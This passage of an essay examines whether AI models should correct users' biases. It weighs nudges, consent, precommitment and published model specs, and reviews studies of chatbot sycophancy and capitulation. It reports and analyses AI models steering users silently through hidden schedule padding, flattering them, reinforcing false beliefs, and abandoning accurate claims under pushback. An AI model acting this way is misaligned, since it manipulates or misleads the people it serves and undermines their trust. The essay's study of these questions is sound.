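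This defense works for the visible default but not for hidden padding, because Maya can't treat the padding as a recommendation if she doesn't know it is there. Tom's answer is a harder case because each of its Apollo examples is real evidence. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* compares two similar influences. A patient called Betty comes to appreciate medical evidence through an influence that may not have been rational. But it left her thinking no worse than her confirmation bias would have, and it served her own goals. The influence on a man called Alan acted directly on his decision, through biases that would not otherwise have affected it. Tom's case resembles Betty's except that his goal was to learn about Mars. Thomas Mitchell adds that communicators who choose who sees which arguments can mislead people even if they use only rational persuasion. Tom would reasonably assume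 that he was reading the same answer as everyone else.

### Many users and one assistant

In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, Koralus (2025) considers what happens when AI mediates a large share of everyone's decisions. His argument can be set out in four steps.

1. Communities find and correct their errors through what he calls decentralized adaptive learning. Many people judge for themselves, act, and respond to the results, as they do in science and in markets.
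2. Every nudge relies on a model of how the world works and which choices turn out well.
3. If centrally controlled assistants apply such models to most decisions, people have fewer chances to discover where the models are wrong.
4. So nudging on this scale weakens the process that would expose the assistants' own mistakes.

One of his examples is retirement saving. For much of the twentieth century, many employees could expect a pension linked to their final salary, so it made sense to accept whatever their employer provided. After pension reforms, the same habit served them badly. A default can suit people today and still leave them less able to notice when it stops suiting them.

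Koralus thinks that personalizing interventions, as Sunstein proposes, makes things worse because it leaves people without a shared experience on which to base a public complaint. For example, only some shoppers might see a warning about sugar. In the extreme case, everyone gets different nudges, and all they have in common is a notice that their AI "may contain nudges in the public interest", which he expects to be about as useful as a cookie banner.

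His alternative defines autonomy as ownership of one's judgments. A person who changes her view because of a question still owns that view, whoever asked the question, if it helped her towards what he calls erotetic equilibrium (from the Greek for questioning), a state in which her judgment would survive the further questions she ought to be able to face. He describes a hurried customer of a delivery service who would normally order fish and vegetables, and would do the same after long reflection. The customer sees a large sign showing what is most popular nearby and orders that instead, for fear of missing out. The sign removed no option and may have been accurate, but the customer would not stand by his choice if he thought it over.

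Koralus wants AI to work like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure a student has faced the central questions but does not try to convert her. Such an assistant would ask Maya what delayed her last few projects and whether it could happen again. If she had a good answer, it would help her plan for six weeks. Koralus cites research in which conversations with AI durably reduced conspiracy beliefs, and he takes it as an early sign that this goal is realistic. But the AI in those conversations was trying to change people's minds, which his tutor avoids.

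He concedes that questions can manipulate and that a tutor's views guide which ones she asks. If one company supplied the questions for hundreds of millions of people, his third step would apply to the questions too. He proposes that communities of inquirers develop them and that each user choose which communities to join, which would help if users did choose. The argument also isn't specific to debiasing, because an assistant that targets no one and gives everyone the same accurate answer still has many people learning through one model. Scale is therefore a better reason to have several independent assistants that are open about what they do than to keep quiet about Maya's overruns, which she can check against her own calendar.

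### How the objections apply to the five actions

The table assumes, as before, that the user has neither asked for correction nor agreed to it.

| Action | Substituted judgment | Insult | Objective attitude | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Answer accurately | Fails | Fails | Fails | Some force, if most people rely on one model |
| 2. Mention the tendency | Fails for Maya; weak for Tom | Holds if the remark is a verdict on her or keeps coming back | Holds if she cannot dispute the record | Weak, since she can check the claim |
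| 3. Offer a counterargument | Weak for Maya; some force for Tom, who had not raised the subject | Some force, and much more if she has said no | As for action 2 | Some force, if millions get the same argument |
| 4. Argue at length | Holds if she cannot easily stop it | Holds in most cases | Holds if only her agreement will end the argument | Holds |
| 5. Steer silently | Holds | Holds on Quong's view; not on Tsai's while she is unaware | Holds | Holds most strongly, since no one can compare or object |

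Tsai's version of the insult doesn't cover silent steering, which conveys nothing to a user who doesn't notice it, and that is a reason not to rely on his version alone. Quong's version requires only a negative judgment behind the act, so it can apply even when the user notices nothing. Maya would presumably feel insulted as soon as she found the padding.

### Whether users would push back

The milder verdicts on mentioning a tendency and offering a counterargument assume that a user who finds the correction unconvincing will reject it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give some reason to doubt that all users would. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They had Claude models rate each relevant conversation for three kinds of "disempowerment potential":

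- Reality distortion: the conversation could lead the user to false beliefs.
- Value judgment distortion: the user hands moral judgments over to the AI.
- Action distortion: she hands over decisions or actions that involve her values, for example by sending a partner messages that the AI wrote.

Severe potential for reality distortion was rare, appearing in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Rates varied widely by subject, with moderate or severe potential of some kind in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but under 1 percent of those on software development. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent,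 including users who regretted sending messages that the AI had drafted. They found no signs of distorted value judgments, but a person who regrets something a month later may never tell the chatbot.

Users mostly asked for the kind of response they got. When the AI judged right and wrong, nearly all users had asked for its verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and few pushed back. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

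The lack of pushback is weak evidence about the typical user, because the raters were looking partly for deference. People who ask for a moral verdict may also respond differently from people who receive a correction they never wanted. Still, some users would probably accept a mistaken diagnosis of their biases, and a company that relied on approval ratings might not find out.

The study also offers support for correction. Claude most often distorted users' beliefs through sycophancy, such as by agreeing that there were elaborate plots against them. Outright fabrication was rare. The rating scheme treats correcting a misunderstanding as harmless and failing to challenge one as a fault. But Sharma and colleagues argue that an AI risks disempowering a user if it substitutes its own value judgments for hers, even with good intentions. Maya's record of overruns is a matter of fact, while her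 preference for tight targets reflects her values. The researchers suggest that an assistant might be less likely to distort a user's judgments if it remembered her values.

### False beliefs that do their holder good

A correction could fully respect a user and still leave her worse off. Bullock raised this possibility about well-being, and the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti raises it about knowledge with her idea of epistemic innocence. An irrational belief is epistemically innocent if it meets two conditions. First, it brings the person a significant epistemic benefit, meaning that it helps her gain or keep things like true beliefs and understanding. A delusion might, for example, calm someone enough that she can take in new information again. Second, she has no available alternative that is less irrational and would bring the same benefit. An alternative can be unavailable because it is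 beyond her reach, because giving up her current belief would be too emotionally painful, or because the better explanation makes no sense to her.

Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, applies the two conditions to four types of user who believe that chatbots are conscious, a belief most experts think the evidence does not support. A newcomer to AI may be innocent, because the belief explains the chatbot's fluent replies and keeps her curious, while talk of a machine predicting text strikes her as absurd. A lonely or bereaved user may be innocent too, because feeling understood can keep her telling her own story, which helps her keep her memories and her sense of who she is. Peters does not excuse people who hold the belief because it makes chatting more fun, or developers who know how the systems work, since both could easily believe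 something better.

These beliefs can have practical benefits as well. Peters cites studies in which companion chatbots eased loneliness, and one in which people who rated the bots as more conscious also viewed them more positively. He also lists drawbacks, including less interest in human company, and warns that the harm done by delusions may vastly outweigh any epistemic benefit. He concludes only that a belief's irrationality is not enough to show that anyone should correct it.

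Whether a belief is innocent mainly affects whether we should blame the believer, and a blameless belief may still be worth correcting. A correction can also change whether the second condition holds. If an assistant explains language models patiently enough for the newcomer to follow, a better belief becomes available to her, and she may lose nothing by adopting it. The same explanation might harm the bereaved user, because she does not lack an explanation. Tom's belief probably isn't innocent, since the accurate account of Apollo is easy to find and nothing suggests that doubting it helps him learn. Even so, he might lose some friends if he gave up the belief.

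This objection applies to open counterarguments as much as to silent steering, because the harm comes from losing the belief. To avoid that harm, an assistant would have to know which of its users are lonely, grieving or ill. People may be especially unwilling to have it record such facts, so an assistant that respected their privacy might know especially little about the users whom a correction would hurt most.

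## The view that correction needs the user's prior consent

Suppose Maya tells her assistant in January, "When I estimate a project, compare it with my record and tell me if it looks low." In March she asks for a six-week schedule, and the assistant replies that nine weeks is likelier. On the consent view, this reply counts as help because she asked for it. Without her request, the same reply would be just as true, but it would be paternalism or close to it. This fits Dworkin's definition of paternalism, which requires, among other things, that the person has not consented. Maya's request also answers most of Tsai's complaint, since the assistant expresses no doubt about her estimates that she hasn't already expressed herself.

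Maya made her request in January, two months before the estimate it applies to, when she had no client waiting and no date to defend. By March she may not want to hear about her record. Her possible change of mind makes the earlier request useful, but it also makes it hard to say how much authority that request has.

### Ulysses and the standing request

The classic case comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. The goddess Circe warns Ulysses about the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear them, so he has his men plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, with orders to leave him there whatever he says. When he hears the song, he begs them to untie him, but they row on.

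The political theorist Jon Elster analyzed such cases in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) as precommitment, or self-binding, in which a person limits her later choices because she expects to choose badly. He revisited the idea in a second book (Elster, 2009, *Preface and Acknowledgments*). In *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect*, Reijula and Hertwig (2020) cite the economist Thomas Schelling's example of pregnant women who ask hospital staff not to keep nitrous oxide in the delivery room because they expect their preferences about pain relief to change during labor.

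Ulysses gave his crew precise orders, so they knew what the danger was, when it would be over, what to do about it and how to treat his pleas. A standing request such as "challenge me when I am overconfident" is much less specific. It plausibly authorizes the assistant to mention a tendency or offer a counterargument, but it doesn't clearly authorize a long argument. It can't authorize silent steering, because a challenge is something a person notices. The word "overconfident" also fits Maya poorly, because her usual error is the planning fallacy. An assistant that took her literally might ignore a six-week estimate unless she added that she was certain of it.

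The request also binds Maya less than the ropes bound Ulysses, because she can read the challenge and still keep her six-week estimate. She could bind herself more tightly by telling the assistant not to send any client a date until she has looked at her last twelve projects.

### Boosts and self-nudges

Psychologists and philosophers have developed boosts, which build a person's own competence, into a broader program for helping people without managing them. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) give examples such as teaching people to read health statistics, use simple accounting rules and precommit. They also offer a test for telling a boost from a nudge. An intervention was probably a nudge if behavior reverts once it is removed, and more likely a boost if the improvement lasts. Maya could apply this test by turning the assistant off for her next few projects and checking whether her estimates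 stayed accurate.

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff think boosts respect autonomy better than nudges that bypass deliberation, because a boost needs the active cooperation of the person, who has to know what it is for and can decline it. They admit that this advantage shrinks if a school makes a boost compulsory, and they don't claim that boosts always work better. A company that charges Maya a monthly fee also has little reason to teach her to manage without its product.

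Self-nudging applies the same idea to a person's surroundings. Reijula and Hertwig suggest that public bodies teach people how nudges work so that they can use them on themselves. Someone who eats too much chocolate spread can keep the jar in the fridge, so that it has to soften before she can spread it. Someone who wants to exercise can appoint a "commitment referee" to track lapses and impose a penalty, such as wearing a rival football team's shirt for a day.

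Proponents argue that this avoids paternalism because no outsider rearranges the person's choices without her knowledge. She understands the method, decides how hard it will be to undo and can even remove options, which a nudge by definition does not do. An assistant that follows Maya's standing request resembles a commitment referee, except that the company still chooses how the assistant detects a bias and words the challenge. Maya would need to know something about those choices before she could call the result her own nudge.

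Reijula and Hertwig offer most of their self-nudges as illustrations, without testing them. The evidence is better for if-then plans, in which a person decides beforehand what to do when a particular situation arises. Maya's plan might be "If a client asks for a date, I'll open my last three projects first." Meta-analyses that Reijula and Hertwig cite found that such plans had medium to large effects on whether people reached their goals. These studies support the planning technique, not an assistant that argues with Maya.

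### Advisors that start from the user's own standards

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes software that takes its moral criteria from the user. For example, if a user says she cares about animal welfare, the advisor gathers the facts and picks a restaurant that meets her standard. All its advice has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this." Many people can't state their principles, so the advisor could ask what they think is right in different situations and work out rules from the answers. It could also rank options by how well they fit the user's principles.

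This lets the advisor correct bias without deciding what its user should value. Giubilini and Savulescu mention people who hold egalitarian principles but whose racist intuitions still distort their judgments. The advisor would hold such a person to equality because she had chosen it. However, Giubilini and Savulescu add some standards of their own. A panel of moral experts would set basic filters, for example against advice to kill or steal. They also hope that the advisor will lead people toward better principles and perhaps act as a "persuader". A user who agreed to have her choices checked against her own values has not agreed to have those values replaced.

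Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, worry about people handing moral decisions to machines. They point out that people disagree about which ethical theory a machine should apply, and argue that obeying it would stifle moral progress. A system built in the nineteenth century, for example, might have preserved that era's views on slavery. They propose instead a Socratic assistant that questions the user and leaves the decision to her. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that AI can do more than human teaching to improve people morally only if it strengthens their capacity to decide reflectively for themselves.

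Like Koralus's tutor, such an assistant can still influence its user through the questions it chooses. Asking Maya "How long did your last three projects take?" directs her to her record, while asking "What is different this time?" encourages her to explain that record away. A standing request for questions is safer than one for verdicts, but it doesn't make the assistant neutral.

Neither pair of philosophers tested a working version of the assistant they proposed. When Nautilus published an interview about the Socratic assistant, some time after ChatGPT appeared, some companies had contacted Lara, but none had developed the assistant commercially.

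DeBiasMe, the student tool that flags possible biases in a prompt, has at least reached the prototype stage. It interrupts students' work to give them a reason to think, a method Lim calls deliberate friction. It interrupts them again after the AI system answers, with an interactive map that links passages in the answer to possible human, statistical and systemic biases. Lim's early tests did not measure whether students' judgment later improved, and Lim expects some flags to make students defensive. Lim also leaves open whether any features should be compulsory, but if students must use the tool to pass a course, their consent can't justify it.

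### When the user's aims change

Even a clear request can become outdated. In June, Maya tells her assistant that she no longer cares much about finishing on time and would rather set tight targets and miss some. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls the resulting difficulty the anchoring problem. An advisor that "drops anchor" holds the user to the values she started with, which may trap her in an aim she has outgrown. One that "chases the horizon" follows whatever she values now, which may help her rationalize every lapse.

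Lang imagines an advisor with two models of its user, one of who she is now and one of who she wants to become. Its advice is meant to narrow the gap. In his main example, a lapsed vegetarian asks whether to eat the meat a generous host has offered. The advisor appeals to her vegetarian ideal, and she replies that this isn't who she is. Assuming no misunderstanding, Lang sees three possible explanations for her reply, which apply to Maya as follows.

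1. The model was wrong. Maya never cared much about deadlines, and the assistant misread her.
2. Maya has changed. She used to care and now doesn't.
3. Maya is giving in. She still wants to finish on time, but is tired of the reminders and has talked herself out of the aim.

If Maya is honest and knows herself well, "I never cared" suggests the first explanation and "I no longer care" suggests the second. But someone who is giving in may say either and believe it. Lang proposes "co-reasoning", a continuing conversation in which both sides have to give reasons. The assistant might ask what changed and whether Maya has felt this way before under pressure. A sudden, major change with little motive needs more explanation than a small one with an obvious cause. Maya has to defend the claim that the new aim is now hers, but not the aim itself.

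Signs of inner conflict can help, but they are unreliable. Someone who feels she is betraying herself may be giving in, and if her old aim now seems foreign to her, she has probably changed. Lang's counterexample is Huckleberry Finn, who felt guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery but was right to help him. If the evidence is inconclusive, Lang would have the advisor leave its models unchanged and wait. In practice this favors the earlier Maya, because the assistant keeps working from her January aims while it waits.

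It isn't obvious that the earlier self deserves this advantage. Reijula and Hertwig note that writers on nudging often assume that long-term preferences are the true ones, and they point to misers as people with too much self-control. A man who loves sweets and accepts the weight gain may be acting on his considered view. They still think that failures of self-control cause more suffering than excessive discipline does. That is a reason to offer people ways to bind themselves, but it doesn't show that a particular user's aim in January should outrank her aim in June.

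Lang's proposal also gives the assistant an advantage in the argument. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz objected that the assistant could always answer, "you felt differently on these 132 prior occasions," and that the user might find this answer hard to resist. Lang replies in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025) that he agrees, but he thinks strong evidence should be hard to resist. The user might learn the same thing from thirty close friends or a long diary.

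Lang is right that a user shouldn't dismiss a long record just because a machine kept it. But thirty friends can notice different things, while one mistake in how the assistant interprets Maya could affect all 132 entries. The entries also show only what she used to feel. They are evidence against her if she says she never held the old aim, but they can't be used to distinguish a real change from a lapse, because her earlier statements would look the same either way.

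### When the user says stop

The conflict is strongest when Maya is most optimistic. A client wants a date within ten minutes, the assistant begins to mention her record, and she types "stop". Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In the story, they have good reason to trust the earlier one. He told them he would plead, and they can see that the Sirens are dangerous because they can't hear the song. Maya's assistant can't judge her situation as independently, because this project may be different and the assistant knows about it mainly from her.

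Dworkin's definition doesn't settle the matter either, because whether continuing is paternalistic depends on whether Maya's consent in January still counts or she has to consent at the time. Someone who defends prior consent therefore needs a rule for withdrawing it, and "stop" could mean at least three things.

If Maya wants to end this challenge, the assistant should stop at once, because otherwise she would have to win an argument to leave it, and obeying her usually results in just one poor estimate. If she said in January that she wanted to see her twelve dates once more before the assistant gave up, it can show them and then stop. If she wants to cancel the standing request, a delay until the next morning could be reasonable, provided she chose it beforehand, much as the owner of the cold chocolate spread has to wait. If she is telling the assistant that her aims have changed, it should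 ask Lang's questions, but they can wait until she has answered the client.

A person might want stronger protection against gambling than against optimistic deadlines. But Reijula and Hertwig report that even for gambling, the law in many countries doesn't let people make binding agreements with their future selves, such as a ban on entering casinos. An assistant that refused to release its user from a promise would be claiming an authority that such laws don't grant.

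### What a user can agree to

Reijula and Hertwig expect people to look for a self-nudge only once they have noticed a problem and want to change, so the bias blind spot limits how many users an assistant could help under the consent view. An assistant can reduce this difficulty by asking Maya, "Would you like me to compare your estimates with your past projects?", which she can answer in a second. If Tom refuses a similar offer to discuss evidence about the moon landing, then on this view the assistant must drop the subject, even though his belief is false.

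A user who consents may still have agreed to less than it seems. Lang acknowledges that users may struggle to predict how a personalized advisor will behave and influence them. If Tom agrees that the assistant may "point out my blind spots", he may be thinking of his spending. An assistant that treated this as permission to argue about Apollo would be exploiting a vague phrase. It could avoid this by naming the subject and giving a sample challenge before he agrees, and by asking again before it applies the permission to a new subject.

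Default settings are a worse basis for consent. Hungary presumes that people are willing organ donors unless they register an objection, and Reijula and Hertwig cite data showing that 99.97 percent had not objected. That doesn't show that nearly everyone had considered the question and agreed. If a company shipped its assistant with "challenge my biases" switched on, most users would probably leave it on too, and the company would learn little about what they wanted. Lang suggests the opposite default for users without strong opinions, which is to give plain factual answers that influence them as little as possible.

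Maya could consent to hidden steering without defeating it, by agreeing to a policy but not being told each time it is applied. She might ask the assistant to lengthen her schedules by up to 50% without showing her where, because she would cut any padding she could see. People who set their watches a few minutes fast do something similar. Her permission covers one task, has an upper limit and serves an aim she has stated. So that she can withdraw it, the assistant could record every change in a log she can open and ask her every few months whether to continue.

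Tom could not give the same kind of permission by agreeing to any improvement the assistant might make to his beliefs. He wouldn't know which beliefs that would involve, and if the steering worked, he might lose the opinions that would have led him to object. Lang compares submitting to a dictatorial assistant with selling oneself into slavery, which Mill thought self-defeating. Lang also argues that an advisor which disregards the user's own perspective isn't personalized to her, even if she asked for it.

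## The view that assistants should answer accurately and target no one's biases

Lang suggested plain factual answers for users without strong opinions, and the fourth view extends them to everyone. On this view, an assistant should give all users the same accurate answer, including relevant facts they may not welcome, but should not target their biases or try to change their opinions.

An assistant can give different people the same answer in different words, since a child and an engineer need different explanations of a rocket engine. Memory can also help an assistant work out what someone is asking. In an example OpenAI (2025) gives its models, a user asks who is on the Giants' roster. An assistant that remembers she follows the San Francisco baseball team can answer about that team rather than the New York football team.

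A user's opinions and biases should not affect which claims the assistant makes or how confidently it makes them. One way to check is to imagine that the assistant's notes recorded the opposite opinion. If the substance of the answer would change, the assistant has either targeted the user or flattered her.

Tom's question about Mars is easy on this view. The length of the flight doesn't depend on what he thinks happened in 1969, so his doubts about the moon landings shouldn't lead his assistant to mention Apollo or to leave it out. If he asks who has walked on the moon, the assistant should name the twelve astronauts, as it would for anyone else. If he asks whether NASA staged the landings, it should say no and give the main evidence.

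Maya's case is harder because her record is evidence about both her and her project. If she asks whether six weeks is realistic, the assistant should use her record, as it would use a builder's record if she asked how long the builder would take. If she only asks for a six-week schedule, then under a strict version of the view the assistant provides one, perhaps adding, as it would for anybody, that such projects often overrun. Under a looser version, the assistant assumes that someone who wants a schedule also wants to know whether she can meet it, so it mentions nine weeks.

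Under the strict version, Maya may miss another deadline. But the assistant doesn't have to diagnose anyone, so it cannot insult Tom or blame Maya for her clients' changes of mind. It may also be almost as persuasive, since fitting arguments to the person has helped only slightly in trials so far.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The first version, from 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind." The October 2025 version develops the idea in much more detail. It prohibits lying, including white lies, and counts it as lying to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. A model must never steer a user in pursuit of its own agenda, such as by emphasizing facts selectively or concealing relevant ones. On contested moral questions, the model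 should normally describe the main positions without taking one. On factual questions, it should follow the evidence. It may tell a user that a theory has no evidence behind it, but it shouldn't try to persuade her.

OpenAI illustrates this with a user who believes the Earth is flat. The model should mention the scientific consensus and ask why he brings it up. If he is curious, it can explain why the horizon looks flat and why a departing ship's hull disappears before its masts. If he just repeats that the Earth is flat, it should stand by its answer and add that it isn't there to persuade him. The model would treat Tom much the same way if he raised the moon landing himself. He could also ask it to try to change his mind, because OpenAI lets its models argue for a position on request. OpenAI's example is a user who writes that taxes are bad and invites the model to persuade him otherwise.

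OpenAI combines the fourth view about opinions with a mild form of unsolicited correction about plans. In another of its examples, a user who is sick of his job asks for a resignation letter and plans to quit the next day. The model has a stored memory that he is saving for a home and wants a stable income. OpenAI wants it to use this user model to point out the conflict before drafting anything, and counts simply writing the letter as a violation. Under the guideline behind this example, the model should briefly note when a conversation seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals, and then respect his decision. The same guideline would probably favor telling Maya about her overruns, since she wants to finish on time.

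Under the October 2025 rules, personalization could override only the lowest tier of instructions, which covers things like tone. Honesty, objectivity and the ban on sycophancy were in a higher tier. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only explicit instructions can override such defaults, so that they don't drift unnoticed. A stored note that Tom distrusts NASA therefore doesn't count as a request for answers that cast doubt on NASA. But a company that builds an app on OpenAI's models can give explicit instructions too. It may, for example, have the model argue against affirmative action, and users may not know. OpenAI promises not to compromise objectivity in this way in ChatGPT.

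OpenAI has since made two relevant revisions to the Spec. In August 2026, it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. In October, it reorganized the document around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The October revision also added guidance on how memories should inform a model's understanding of what a user intends and prefers. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and judged them "philosophically and practically similar". He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases.

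Anthropic takes a similar position in its January 2026 constitution for Claude. It wants Claude to share relevant information by default, to state plainly what clear evidence shows even when some people won't like it, and generally to keep its own opinions on hot-button issues to itself. The two companies differ more on how far a business customer can weaken honesty. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells a bot to hide that it runs on GPT-4, and OpenAI accepts the bot replying that it isn't sure. Anthropic lets Claude keep the underlying model confidential but not deny being Claude. Anthropic also stresses that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them toward its views could affect a whole society, a concern similar to Koralus's worry about scale.

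### Why doing nothing is not neutral

These rules describe the companies' aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. One reason to write such rules down is that assistants without them tend toward sycophancy rather than neutrality.

Companies train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers. Raters sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to an accurate one, so training rewards agreement. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Mrinank Sharma and others that found sycophancy across assistants trained this way and traced it partly to the ratings. Customers may not push companies to fix the problem. The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, mentions studies in which sycophantic AI advice on personal conflicts made people like the assistant more but left them less willing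 to take responsibility or repair the conflict.

Open flattery is the easiest kind of sycophancy to notice, but an assistant can also adopt the user's framing of a question, play down evidence against her view, or describe uncertainty in a way that favors it. Maya's assistant might call six weeks "ambitious but achievable". Tom's might say that questions remain about the Apollo photographs. Neither reply contains much praise, but each strengthens a bias that the assistant was supposed to leave alone. To leave users' biases alone, a developer therefore has to train the model against sycophancy and test whether the training worked.

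### Whether memory makes assistants more agreeable

An assistant that remembers a user has more of that user's views to agree with. The most direct evidence on this comes from research presented in 2026 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, and summarized by The Scholarly Kitchen. The researchers used two weeks of interactions between 38 people and language models as context, and compared how five models answered with and without it. The models often agreed with users more when they had the context. For three of the five, a condensed profile of the user produced the largest increase. One model showed no significant change.

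The study included 38 people and its results varied widely, so it doesn't establish that memory always makes assistants agree more. One model showed no significant change, so developers may be able to avoid the problem. More agreement is also sometimes justified. An assistant that knows Maya has just hired two people may have good reason to accept a shorter schedule. But the result for profiles is worrying because they resemble the summaries that ChatGPT and Gemini now keep. A summary may be especially risky because it drops the circumstances in which a person said something. Tom's passing remark about the moon landing could become a note that he is skeptical of NASA, which the assistant then reads before every answer about space.

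The Scholarly Kitchen recommends that assistants store preferences about presentation, such as length and tone, separately from the user's beliefs and earlier conclusions. This would suit the fourth view well. The assistant could load "prefers short answers" into every conversation and "doubts the moon landing" only when Tom refers to it. Maya's project dates fit neither category, and an assistant would need to look them up when she asks about timing.

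Users can roughly check how memory affects an assistant's answers by asking the same question in their usual account and in a temporary chat that doesn't use memory. If only the tone differs, memory is affecting the answer in the way most people want. If the sources, the stated uncertainty or the conclusion differ, memory may be changing the substance too. Since a model can give different answers to the same question anyway, users need to repeat the comparison a few times before attributing a difference to memory.

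### How models respond when users disagree

An accurate first answer does little good if the assistant abandons it as soon as the user objects. Alnasser and colleagues tested this with 14 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. They wrote 210 questions asking for facts, explanations or advice on subjects such as health, law, politics and science. After each model answered, the researchers sent a scripted objection. Some objections simply disagreed, either mildly ("I don't think that's quite right") or strongly ("That's completely false"). Others attacked the model's evidence, its competence or its right to give advice. Pairing each question with the objections that suited it produced 2,310 scenarios, and testing all the models on them produced 32,340 replies.

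The models kept their original claim in 65 percent of replies, softened it in 18 percent, dropped it in 15 percent and replaced it with a different claim in 1.5 percent. But 85 percent of replies validated the user by apologizing, praising her or expressing agreement. A third of replies contained an explicit apology, and 59 percent of those left the claim unchanged. If Tom objected to an answer about Apollo, he might well read "I apologize for the confusion" followed by the same answer. He could reasonably take the apology as a concession, although the researchers did not study how people interpret such replies.

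The models differed widely. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8 percent of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40 percent. GPT-5.2 had helped write the questions, which might have given it some advantage. The results did not closely track how capable the models were. Models also deferred to an outside authority in 28 percent of replies about advice, compared with 6 percent of replies about facts. The rate rose to 57 percent for health advice, where they often told the user to see a doctor.

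A language model labeled what had happened to the claim in each reply. Its labels matched a human expert's about 71 percent of the time, slightly more often than two human experts' labels matched each other. It is therefore hard to tell a kept claim from a softened one, but judges agreed more on whether a model had kept or dropped its claim.

A model can also keep a claim that is wrong. A good assistant changes its answer when the user offers new evidence, but not when she is merely displeased. The scripted objections contained little evidence, so most of the reversals look unjustified, though an objection could still lead a model to correct a real mistake. Alnasser and colleagues cite a more direct test by Laban and others (2024), in which models reversed their answers about 46 percent of the time after a simple "are you sure?" and their accuracy fell by 17 percent on average. The two studies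 used different models and tasks, so the lower reversal rate in 2026 doesn't prove that assistants have improved. The 2026 tests also gave the models no information about the user, so they don't show whether Tom's assistant would give in sooner because it has a record of his views.

### Selected facts and slanted questions

Critics of the fourth view can reply that an accurate answer steers people too, because no answer contains every true fact. If Tom asks about the evidence for the landings, the assistant might start with the reflectors on the moon, the rock samples or the Soviet Union's failure to object, and its choice may affect what he believes. OpenAI lists selective emphasis as a form of steering. On this objection, an assistant that claims to target no one still steers people, but through a general policy that users are less likely to notice.

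Defenders of this view should concede that an assistant influences people by choosing which facts to include. Their view depends on whether it chooses facts for their importance to the question or for their likely effect on the person asking. Outsiders can check the first kind of choice, because Tom and a retired NASA engineer can ask the same question, compare answers, and argue about whether something important was left out. If the assistant had chosen Tom's facts to suit his psychology, a difference between the two answers would prove little, because it would be intended. A common answer can still mislead everyone in the same way, even if all its facts are true, but at least people can find the fault together.

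The problem is worse when the question is slanted. Suppose Tom asks which oddities in the Apollo photographs NASA has never explained. An assistant could go through the photographs one by one, give both sides fairly each time, and leave him believing that there are unexplained oddities. Lim noted that confirmation bias can enter a conversation through the wording of a prompt. Making the assistant less effusive doesn't fix this. Neither does connecting it to the web, which, as The Scholarly Kitchen points out, makes more evidence available but doesn't automatically broaden the question. The assistant may still search in the user's terms and rank sources that support the user's view higher.

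Defenders of this view reply that accuracy applies to a question's premise as well as to its answer. The assistant should first tell Tom that the commonly cited oddities have ordinary explanations. The sky has no stars, for example, because the astronauts set their cameras for a brightly lit surface. Anyone who asked Tom's question would get the same correction, so the assistant doesn't need to know anything about him. Maya's premise of six weeks is doubtful but not false, so the assistant can build the schedule and state that it works only if no stage overruns.

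This reply works less well for a series of questions. Someone deciding on an operation might ask ten questions about its risks and none about its benefits. Even if her questions contained no false premises and every answer was accurate, she could come away with a lopsided picture. Within one conversation, the assistant can mention the benefits and stay consistent with the fourth view, because it would do so for anyone who had asked those ten questions. If she asked them over six months, it could notice the pattern only by keeping a record of what she tends to look for, and pointing out the pattern would be hard to distinguish from correcting her confirmation bias.

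## Do conversations with AI reduce false beliefs?

Suppose Tom's assistant argues with him about the moon landing and leaves him annoyed but as sure as before. If that usually happened, there would be no benefit to weigh against his autonomy. Trout expected little from getting people to reason their way out of a bias. Many psychologists were even more pessimistic about conspiracy theories. They thought these theories gave believers something they wanted, such as a feeling of control or of being special, so believers would resist evidence however good it was. Partly because conspiracy beliefs were thought to be so hard to change, most trials of debunking dialogues have been about them.

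### The 2024 experiments

Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported the best-known trial in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, September 2024). They suspected that earlier corrections had failed by being too general. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people who believe the same one may rely on different evidence, so a standard rebuttal can miss the reasons that matter to either of them. A language model can answer whatever reasons a person gives. This argument tailoring requires no record of who the person is.

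The researchers recruited American adults online. In the first experiment, participants rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories, then described one they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarized each description in one sentence, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis included only people who had described an actual conspiracy theory, rated it at 50 or higher and agreed that the summary was accurate.

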